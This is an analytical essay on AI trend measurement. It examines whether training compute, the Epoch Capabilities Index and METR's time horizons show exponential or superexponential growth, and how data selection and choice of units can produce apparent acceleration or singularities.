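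### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the doubling time of the largest training runs since 2012 at 3.4 months. It based this on 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail to estimate that compute. The earliest big success on the chart was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from October 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute.

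The individual estimates were good. OpenAI calculated AlexNet's compute by counting operations and again from training time and chip speed, and the results differed by 7%. The choice of systems affected the trend much more. OpenAI left important results that used little compute out of its trend and listed them in an appendix to the post. One was the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its model took about 15 times as much compute to train as AlexNet, and a line between the two doubles every 14 months.

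OpenAI's rule was reasonable for a study of the largest runs, but a line fitted to a few record-setting runs depends heavily on the last one, and the last one here, AlphaGo Zero, was extreme. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used by the largest run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, while OpenAI's trend implied about ten doublings. The language model GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

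A single record can substantially distort a growth rate, as later data show. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train according to Epoch AI, roughly 2,500 times as many as AlphaGo Zero. Training compute doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and every eight months from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4. Over the whole period from AlexNet to Grok 4, it doubled every 5.2 months.

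### What larger datasets found

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" models released since 1952. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet a test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. For models from 2020 onward, which had not had time to gather citations, they relied on their own judgment.

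Sevilla and colleagues' dataset has 31 models from OpenAI's period, about twice as many as OpenAI used, and gives a similar doubling time of 3.7 months. Extending the period to February 2022 lengthened the doubling time to 5.7 months. They think the main reason is that companies with large budgets began a separate series of very large models in late 2015, and that OpenAI had fitted one line to both series.

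In their split of the data at December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months before the split and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. Both halves can grow faster than the whole only because the second fitted line starts at about a twentieth of the level where the first ends. The AlphaGo programs pull up the end of the first line.

In May 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates and separately analyzed "frontier" models, those among the ten largest when released. AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master still distorted the frontier trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterward. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), covers language models that were among the five largest when published.

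| Source | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, large systems | 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 milestone models | 2012 to 2017 | 3.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 milestone models | 2012 to 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.0 months |
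| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at release | 2020 to November 2026 | 5.2 months |

The last row is equivalent to growth of 5 times a year. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for the largest language models since mid-2020 was the same, so two and a half more years of data did not change it. If growth were hyperbolic, the estimate should have risen as the end date moved later.

Growth at this pace may be hard to sustain. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year, down from about 6 in 2023. If training compute and the computing power of chips sold keep growing at these rates, the share of new chips needed for the largest training runs will double every year.

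### More models, higher records

Record training compute can rise even if the typical model's compute doesn't change. Suppose the logarithm of training compute follows a fixed bell curve across models. The more models companies release, the more compute the largest one is likely to have used.

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the expected gap between the largest and smallest of 10 draws from a bell curve as 3.078 standard deviations, and 5.015 for 100 draws. The curve is symmetric, so the largest draw averages half that gap above the mean. The other two rows of the table use a formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. The last column assumes one standard deviation is a factor of ten in compute.

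| Models released | Largest, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest compared with a typical model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 times |
| 100 | 2.51 | 320 times |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1,700 times |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 7,000 times |

Going from 10 models to 100 raises the record about ninefold. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it a little over fivefold, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it about fourfold.

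Now let the typical model's compute grow at a constant rate μ as well. If n is the number of models released each year, m(n) is the middle column of the table and σ is the standard deviation of log compute, the expected record in year t is

ln(record) = a + μ·t + σ·m(n)

The shape of the record curve depends on how n changes:

- If n stays the same, the records lie above the typical models by a fixed amount. The line is higher but has the same slope.
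- If n grows at a constant percentage rate, the records also grow faster than the typical model. But each doubling of n adds less than the last, so on a log scale the line bends slightly downward.
- If n rises quickly and then levels off, the records speed up and then return to their old pace. Data that end during the rise will look superexponential.

For example, suppose the typical model's compute quadruples every year, and companies go from releasing 10 models a year in 2020 to 100 in 2022. Over those two years, the record grows about 12-fold a year, doubling every 3.3 months instead of every six. This would look like a clear acceleration to an analyst in 2022, but like a single step by 2026.

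The number of notable models has mostly grown steadily. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the number with compute estimates grew 18% a year from 2010, reaching 44 in 2023, which implies about five in 2010. Assuming the same factor of ten for the spread, that increase would make the yearly record grow about 20% a year faster than the typical model. In Epoch AI's 2024 data, training compute grew 5.3 times a year for the ten largest models and 4.1 times for notable models, so the largest grew 29% a year faster. More releases could explain a good part of that gap, but the calculation is rough because it treats training runs as random draws, and companies plan their largest ones.

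Epoch AI also found that training compute has a heavier tail than a bell curve, with a few models far larger than the rest. This changes the second case because, if the tail of log compute shrinks exponentially, every tenfold increase in releases raises the record by the same factor, so the line becomes steeper but stays straight. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) proves a theorem linking the largest draw to the number of draws and the shape of the tail. With thin tails, the maximum grows exponentially only if the number of draws grows combinatorially, like the number of possible recipes from a growing list of ingredients. Growth of 18% a year is far slower, so more releases alone would not bend the record curve upward for long.

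A change in which small models enter the dataset is more likely to cause a false bend. The largest models count as notable immediately, but a small one may need years to collect citations, so small models from the most recent years are especially likely to be missing. Their absence raises the average at the end of the series. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them were notable. This bias is a reason to trust the frontier trend more than the trend in all notable models.

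The frontier trend also depends less on which models are included than a line fitted only to record-setters. When Epoch AI varied the cutoff between the 5 and the 20 largest models, estimated growth stayed between 5.2x and 5.4x per year. Sevilla and colleagues warn that outliers are likely to dominate a regression on record-setters. Their own estimate of record-setter growth after 2015 was noticeably lower when they included the two AlphaGo programs.

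### Joining a slow era to a fast one

In Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010, close to the two-year doubling of transistor counts under Moore's law, and every 5.7 months after that. On a log scale, the series from 1952 to 2022 bends upward, as a hyperbola would.

Researchers identified these eras mostly by judgment. In its original post, OpenAI divided the years up to 2017 into four eras by looking at the graph. After adding older systems, it described two eras, with the change around 2012. Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 as a boundary because by then researchers were already training large models on graphics chips and deep networks were winning competitions. They found no visible jump at that date, and moving the boundary to 2012 hardly changed the growth rates.

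"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" is less careful with its third era, the very large models from late 2015. The paper picked these models out by eye, then looked for a numerical threshold that would select the same ones. Lowering the threshold only raised their doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But the paper says it is uncertain whether large models are a separate category.

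Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate lines to the periods before and after 2010 but did not formally test for a break. Their confidence intervals imply that the two growth rates differ by about four standard errors, enough to pass a breakpoint test even at the stricter threshold required when the break date is chosen from the data. The main weakness is that they had only 19 models for the 58 years before 2010.

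A real change in the growth rate could still be part of a smooth curve, a possibility Epoch AI raised in 2024 but left for later work. By a simple calculation from the published rates, a hyperbola that grows as much as the two fitted lines do in 1952–2010 and 2010–2022 has a scale exponent B of about 0.06 and a singularity in late 2027. On that curve, compute would have been growing about 60-fold a year by the start of 2024. It would have increased several billion-fold between the start of 2020 and the end of 2025, but the largest language models have grown only about 10,000-fold since 2020. Two straight lines describe the later data much better than the hyperbola does.

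Epoch AI formally compared four curves on training compute data from 2010 to May 2024: a simple exponential, an exponential with a change of slope, one with a sudden jump, and a hyperbola. It also refitted all four to 1,000 random resamples of the data. For all notable models, the hyperbola's BIC was 3 points worse than the simple exponential's, and the hyperbola was preferred in 24% of resamples. For the ten largest models, its BIC was 37 points worse and it was never preferred. The best fits to the ten largest had a break around 2018, where growth slowed.

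Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of any break, so this comparison could not have detected an acceleration in only the newest models. It is still good evidence against hyperbolic growth over the whole period.

Epoch AI tentatively attributes the slowdown to early deep learning experiments being small compared with the computers available. Researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at about 10^22 operations. Language models' training compute grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the largest ones also slowed, to about 5-fold a year, around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds. An analyst who looked only at language models before 2020 would have mistaken this catching up for a faster trend.

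### Superexponential trends in information technology

The best-known statistical case for superexponential progress in computing is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It studies six measures that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee compiled. These are data stored per unit of volume, cable bandwidth and calculation speed, plus a version of each per dollar. Five of the series start in the 19th century, and all six include only world records and join several technological eras. The calculation series, for example, starts with mechanical calculators and continues through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

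Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve that can be slower than exponential, exponential or hyperbolic, depending on one constant, the negative of the scale exponent B. They also let errors persist from one year to the next. B was significantly above zero in all six series, so they rejected exponential growth.

Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with a double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a fitted date. The joined exponentials had a better BIC than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential did worse than the hyperbola on four. The researchers considered the differences too small to choose a model, and the singularity dates too uncertain to use. The title's "superexponential" is therefore stronger than the result, because a single change of slope fits the data about as well.

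One objection to the two-piece curve is that if a trend can change once, it can change again, which makes the curve a poor forecasting tool. That is a fair complaint about forecasts, but a change of slope is a plausible description of the past when one kind of machine replaces another. Nordhaus found a major break around World War II in his own data on computer speeds. Selecting only records is less likely to explain the bend, because a growing number of candidates usually bends a log-scale record curve the other way.

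Later data did not show the shrinking doubling times that a hyperbola requires. Rieber and a co-author, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, extended Koh and Magee's series for calculations per dollar and found that it was still growing exponentially. Other trends slowed:

- Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004.
- The capacity of memory chips (DRAM) doubled about every 18 months for two decades, then every two years from 1998, and only once between 2006 and 2010.
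- Hard drives stopped getting steadily cheaper after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in 2011.

None of the trends sped up, although some of these measures differ from the ones Nagy and colleagues used, and a flood is not evidence about the underlying technology.

Evidence from other technologies supports the same conclusion. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a series of studies in which the records for individual technologies improve at a constant rate over the long term. The group behind the 2011 paper later compared forecasting rules across many industries. Scientific American reports that Wright's law, which ties a product's cost to how much of it people have made, was the most accurate, and that Moore's law, which assumes a constant growth rate, was nearly as accurate for forecasts of up to a few decades.

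## Benchmark scores and the choice of units

Training compute is measured in units that add up. A run of 10^26 operations uses ten times as much compute as one of 10^25, so the growth rate of training compute has a definite value. AI capability has no such unit. Researchers give models the same test questions and count the right answers, which shows which model did better but not how much more capable it is. Calling the growth of a capability superexponential has no meaning until someone chooses a unit.

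### One series on three scales

Suppose a company releases a better model every year, and we know only the order of the models. The table shows three ways to number them.

| Year | Equal steps | Doubling | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 7 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | infinite |

All three columns rank the models identically, so testing which model is better can't show which column is right. The singularity in the last column comes entirely from the labels, and that scale would have no number for an even better model released in year 8.

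Multiplying every value by a constant does not change the doubling times or the singularity date. Raising every value to a power k turns an exponential into another exponential with its doubling time divided by k. A hyperbola keeps its singularity date, and its scale exponent changes from B to B/k. An analyst who knows capability up to an unknown power can therefore still tell an exponential from a hyperbola, but one who knows only the order of the values cannot.

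Raw benchmark scores have a ceiling, which can make steady progress look like it is slowing. If a model's odds of answering correctly rise 2.7-fold each year, its score goes from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three years. The yearly gains shrink from 23 points to 7, although the odds keep growing at the same rate.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale of model capability. It combines many benchmarks because early models score near zero on hard ones and recent models score near 100% on easy ones. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index covers 41 benchmarks, linked through models that took several of them. If two models took different benchmarks and a third model took both, the third model's scores show which benchmark is harder.

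Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope sets how sharply a benchmark separates models near its own level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21.

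Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. The zero is arbitrary, so these values do not imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Epoch AI regards equal steps on the scale as equivalent, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

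Gregory Lewis disputed this in an August 2026 essay on why AI capability has no good vertical axis. The equal steps come from the S-shaped curve in the formula, which Epoch AI assumed by convention. On any one benchmark, a rise from 50% to 88% counts as twice as large as a rise from 27% to 50% only because that curve is logistic. Lewis says other S-curves can fit benchmark data just as well and would space the models differently. He thinks this has little effect on the overall picture, since replacing every ECI score with its rank gives nearly the same graph. He worries more that people write new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the scale changes along with the models it measures.

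### How METR turns success rates into minutes

METR attaches its scores to something outside the test, the time people take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and the current version uses 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable time and relies on an expert's estimate.
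2. Each AI attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the AI's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the AI's time horizon.

The fitted curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon and β is the slope. The odds of success are therefore (h/t)^β. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, an AI succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The AI itself usually works much faster than the people did, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so a four-hour horizon does not mean four hours of work by the machine.

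### The same progress on two axes

Lewis sets two graphs of AI progress side by side. The ECI rises in a shallow, nearly straight line, while time horizons in minutes curve upward. He calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis".

In METR's formula, ln h and ln t take the places of C and D in Epoch AI's. Both methods estimate a capability score from an S-curve, and METR then takes the exponential of that score to convert it into minutes. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long. Lewis found that the plain share of METR's tasks that a model solves gives much the same answer, with each six percentage points corresponding to about one doubling.

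He suggests that the exponential comes from human completion times rather than from AI progress. The time a person needs rises very steeply as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might finish an exam question in an hour that would take an untrained adult weeks with the textbooks, but few would say the student is hundreds of times as able. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired professionals on tasks drawn from METR's code. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, an AI that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon.

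Treating minutes as units of capability also gives odd results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, this gain of 426 minutes would exceed all the progress AI had made up to Opus 4.5. The gain is only 1.3 doublings, which is why most analysts plot horizons on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, superexponential growth means that ln h, the log of the horizon, rises at an increasing rate. That has a definite meaning for AI ability only if equal steps in ln h are equal steps in ability.

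Lewis gives a reason to doubt this. METR's tasks come from three collections: 66 very short tasks, 157 mostly longer ones and five large research problems. The share of tasks solved starts rising faster at about 25%, near the point where the short tasks run out. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply. If a task has ten steps that must all succeed, raising reliability on each step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 35% to 60%. METR's curve has one slope for each AI, so it can't allow for tasks that differ in this way.

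Benchmarks released from 2024 onward also have steeper slopes in the ECI, by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Epoch AI found an acceleration in 2024 in several measures and connects it with the arrival of reasoning models. Because of the steeper slopes, Lewis suspects that this acceleration could be a distortion the measures share, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. There is less reason to suspect this of the ECI than of time horizons, because Epoch AI estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. A steeper benchmark should then create a false bend in the trend only if the logistic curve is the wrong shape for it.

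### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether equal steps in ln t are equal steps in difficulty for AIs. Using the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, they replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and ln t with a flexible curve that can only rise. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 3-minute one. Growth in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less progress than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the METR-style baseline on all 12 measures.

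A made-up example shows how this affects a trend. Suppose an AI's ability rises by one unit every six months. Each unit adds one doubling of task length, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds four. The last column shows what a straight-line conversion, correct at both ends, would give.

| Month | Ability | Actual horizon | Horizon from a straight-line conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
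| 6 | 1 | 2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 12 | 2 | 32 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 18 | 3 | 64 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 24 | 4 | 128 minutes | 128 minutes |

Ability rises steadily throughout, but the doubling time of the actual horizon falls from six months to six weeks by month 12, then returns to six months by month 18. A hyperbola fitted to the data at month 12 would put a singularity soon afterwards.

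Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score for each AI without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. A line through METR's graph may therefore show the growth of ability quite well, even though its labels in minutes are off. The corrections are largest for six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the era of GPT-4. The methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch cannot explain fast growth in 2026.

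The nearly straight relation between task length and difficulty that holds up to a day may not continue for tasks of a week or a month. If difficulty rises more slowly with length beyond a day, time horizons will leap without any change in the pace of progress, and if it rises faster, they will stall.

### Horizons that become infinite

An AI's horizon is finite only if there is some task length beyond which it fails more than half the time. An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon. If anyone ever builds one, horizons must at some point outgrow every exponential. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, calls this a good argument in a January 2026 note for METR, but adds that there is little data on how sharply the growth curve will bend upward. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the parameter for that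 sharpness can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

A time-horizon curve can bend upward without faster progress. Suppose an AI's success rate levels off on very long tasks, and that plateau rises by two percentage points a year. In the year the plateau passes 50%, the 50% time horizon becomes infinite, even though reliability has improved no faster than before.

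The argument also assumes that people succeed on at least half of very long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* points out that METR's human participants had a fitted success rate of 22% on 16-hour tasks, and extending the curve gives about 3% on month-long ones. An AI that only matched the participants' success rates would have a finite 50% horizon. METR puts little weight on these rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

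The same post proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task on which the AI is more reliable than people. If the log-odds of success are a₁ − b₁·log t for the AI and a₂ − b₂·log t for people, the two lines cross where

log t = (a₁ − a₂) / (b₁ − b₂)

AIs already do better than people on short tasks, but their reliability has dropped faster as tasks get longer. As the difference between these rates of decline shrinks toward zero, the task length at which AIs and people are equally reliable goes to infinity. The table uses base-2 logarithms, time in minutes and a gap of 2 between a₁ and a₂.

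| Gap between the slopes | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 minutes |
| 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| 0.3 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.2 | 17 hours |
| 0.1 | 2 years |
| 0 | infinite |

The gap shrinks by the same amount in every row, but the horizon grows faster than a hyperbola because here its logarithm is hyperbolic.

On the real data, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The hyperbola received 99% of the AIC weight for the human-relative horizon and 45% for METR's, though the author warns that these weights depend heavily on which early models are left out. Both series come from the same AIs attempting the same tasks, so the difference in shape comes from the choice of unit.

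The human-relative unit is also very sensitive to the human baseline near the crossing. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, for Claude Opus 4.5. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the model's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes.

### Estimates at the edge of the task suite

METR's ordinary horizons have a milder version of this problem, because few tasks remain that strong models fail. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, which raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. None lasts more than 30 hours. A strong model's estimated success rate on very long tasks therefore depends mostly on assumptions.

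In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR tested how much those assumptions matter, using Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. He first edited the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, even though its record was now strictly better. In the real data the model had failed a few easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping more gently, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks.

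Excluding the public tasks, roughly 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did so well on the five research problems among them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems. The same exclusion moved the horizon of most other models by only 5% to 10%.

Human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. This bias raises the estimated horizons of the strongest models most. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though Barry stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

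These choices matter a great deal for a claim of acceleration. The headline figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart, imply a doubling time of 1.9 months. Using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6 and leaving Opus 4.5 unchanged raises it to 4.5 months. All the estimates for Opus 4.6 lie within the published 95% interval, which Cotra (2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But a curve fitted to the point estimates will still bend at the end of the series, where a hyperbola is most sensitive.

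The dispute also affects horizons measured at 80% reliability. Most of Barry's alternatives lengthen METR's recent 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

METR has warned since May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. By the time of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it was using new and harder tasks. A trend that spans the old and new tasks therefore includes another change of test.

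### Why human time might still be the right unit

The best defense of time horizons is that human time means something outside the test. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so automating a ten-hour task replaces ten times the wages that automating a one-hour task does, while ECI points have no market price. Cotra, who works at METR, considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. Lewis grants that doing tasks twice as long is a reasonable stand-in for being twice as productive.

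Whose time METR measures affects the horizons more than the doubling time. If better engineers finished every task in half the time, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

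Errors that grow with task length are more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger engineers had attempted the harder tasks, a pattern that could change the doubling time. Kwa relays a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured acceleration of horizons in 2025. If the recorded time for every task above four hours were twice the true time, a model whose horizon passed four hours would be credited with about one doubling too many.

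Time horizons are also less closely linked to wages than they may seem. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with real prices, and OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it. Kwa says he still does not know why. He also notes that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work an AI can take over, because someone must check the results, and failures on longer tasks may take longer to repair. METR counts 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so the horizon measures the length of the jobs an AI can do, not how many such jobs the economy contains.

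Human time is therefore a good unit for measuring the length of well-specified software tasks that an AI has an even chance of completing. That length can grow superexponentially in a well-defined sense, which would matter to anyone planning to delegate such tasks. Extending a finding of superexponential growth to AI capability in general requires assuming that equal ratios of human time are equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that this assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody has tested it beyond about a day.

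## Exponential or faster: the dispute over METR's time-horizon trend

People who expect superexponential AI progress usually point to METR's graph of time horizons. METR's published doubling time fell from about seven months in March 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026, as it would if doublings were getting shorter. But METR also changed its models, its tasks and the period it fitted, and any of these changes can affect the estimated doubling time.

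### METR's successive estimates

The March 2025 paper by Kwa, West and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months. It used 170 tasks and frontier models from GPT-2 (2019) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of just under an hour. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible acceleration to a doubling every four months in 2024. A month later, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically. Few record-setting models come out in any one year, so a one-year rate depends heavily on where the trend line starts.

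METR kept testing new models on the same tasks. By November 2025 it had tested 33, of which 17 set a record when released, and the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, including 11 of the record-setters. It skipped models that companies had withdrawn, that needed major changes to run on its new software, or that were far from the frontier. None of the 14 predated 2023, so for the trend since 2019 METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

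| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two recent doubling times are about a fifth shorter on the new tasks, although the AIs are the same. The trend became steeper because the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near its start, fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, near its end, rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it says is natural when updating a set of tasks without a rigid selection rule. Human testers had timed six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the old set, but only five of the 31 in the new one. The times for the rest are estimates.

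METR (2026) made a smaller revision in March, correcting a modeling mistake. This cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so the recent trend became only slightly less steep.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The best public models had reached a time horizon of 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, though 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

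METR's time horizon covers only tasks that a program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. A trend fitted to program-scored tasks could continue for years without showing how fast models improve at work like designing evaluations.

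METR also does not measure every model. Its list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. METR tends to prioritize models that matter for judging the risks of autonomous AI, and those may well be stronger than average. The omissions could therefore bias the trend, whereas random omissions would only make it noisier.

### Where the pace changed

A fitted doubling time is an average over its period. Calculating the pace between well-known models can show whether doublings were getting steadily shorter. The horizons below are METR's, and all but the first and last are on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. According to METR's January note, GPT-2's horizon could be anywhere from half a second to three seconds. The last row gives a range because the best public model of November 2026 may have come out some weeks before METR reported on it.

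| From | To | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 (0.5 to 3 seconds) | GPT-4, March 2023 (3.5 minutes) | 6.1 to 8.7 | 5.6 to 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o, May 2024 (6 minutes) | 0.8 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (1 hour) | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (4.9 hours) | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Best public model, November 2026 (27 hours) | 2.5 | 4 to 5 |

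If growth were hyperbolic, the last column would shrink with each row. Instead, progress nearly stopped for a year after GPT-4, was fastest between mid-2024 and early 2025, and has been somewhat slower since. METR's error bars on each horizon have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the difference between 3.9 months and 4 to 5 months isn't meaningful, but the difference between 18 months and 2.8 months is too large to dismiss as noise.

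Fits that start in 2024 show the fastest growth because they begin at the end of the flat stretch. A fit from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 shows slower growth, with a doubling every five months, because GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date. Neither starting point is wrong, but comparing a fit from 2019 with one from 2024 means comparing a long average with the steepest part of the record.

The choice of units probably did not cause the 2024 burst, because METR's published horizons closely match the ability scores that Nguyen and Fithian computed without converting them to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend.

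GPT-2's time horizon has little effect on the long-run slope, as METR points out, but it does affect how much the trend curves upward. If GPT-2's horizon was half a second, horizons doubled every 5.6 months until GPT-4, and the later pace is only modestly faster. If it was three seconds, they doubled every eight months over the same period, and the trend curves upward much more. The case for faster-than-exponential growth over the full seven years therefore depends partly on how long a person takes to do tasks that last a second or two.

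### AI 2027's curve

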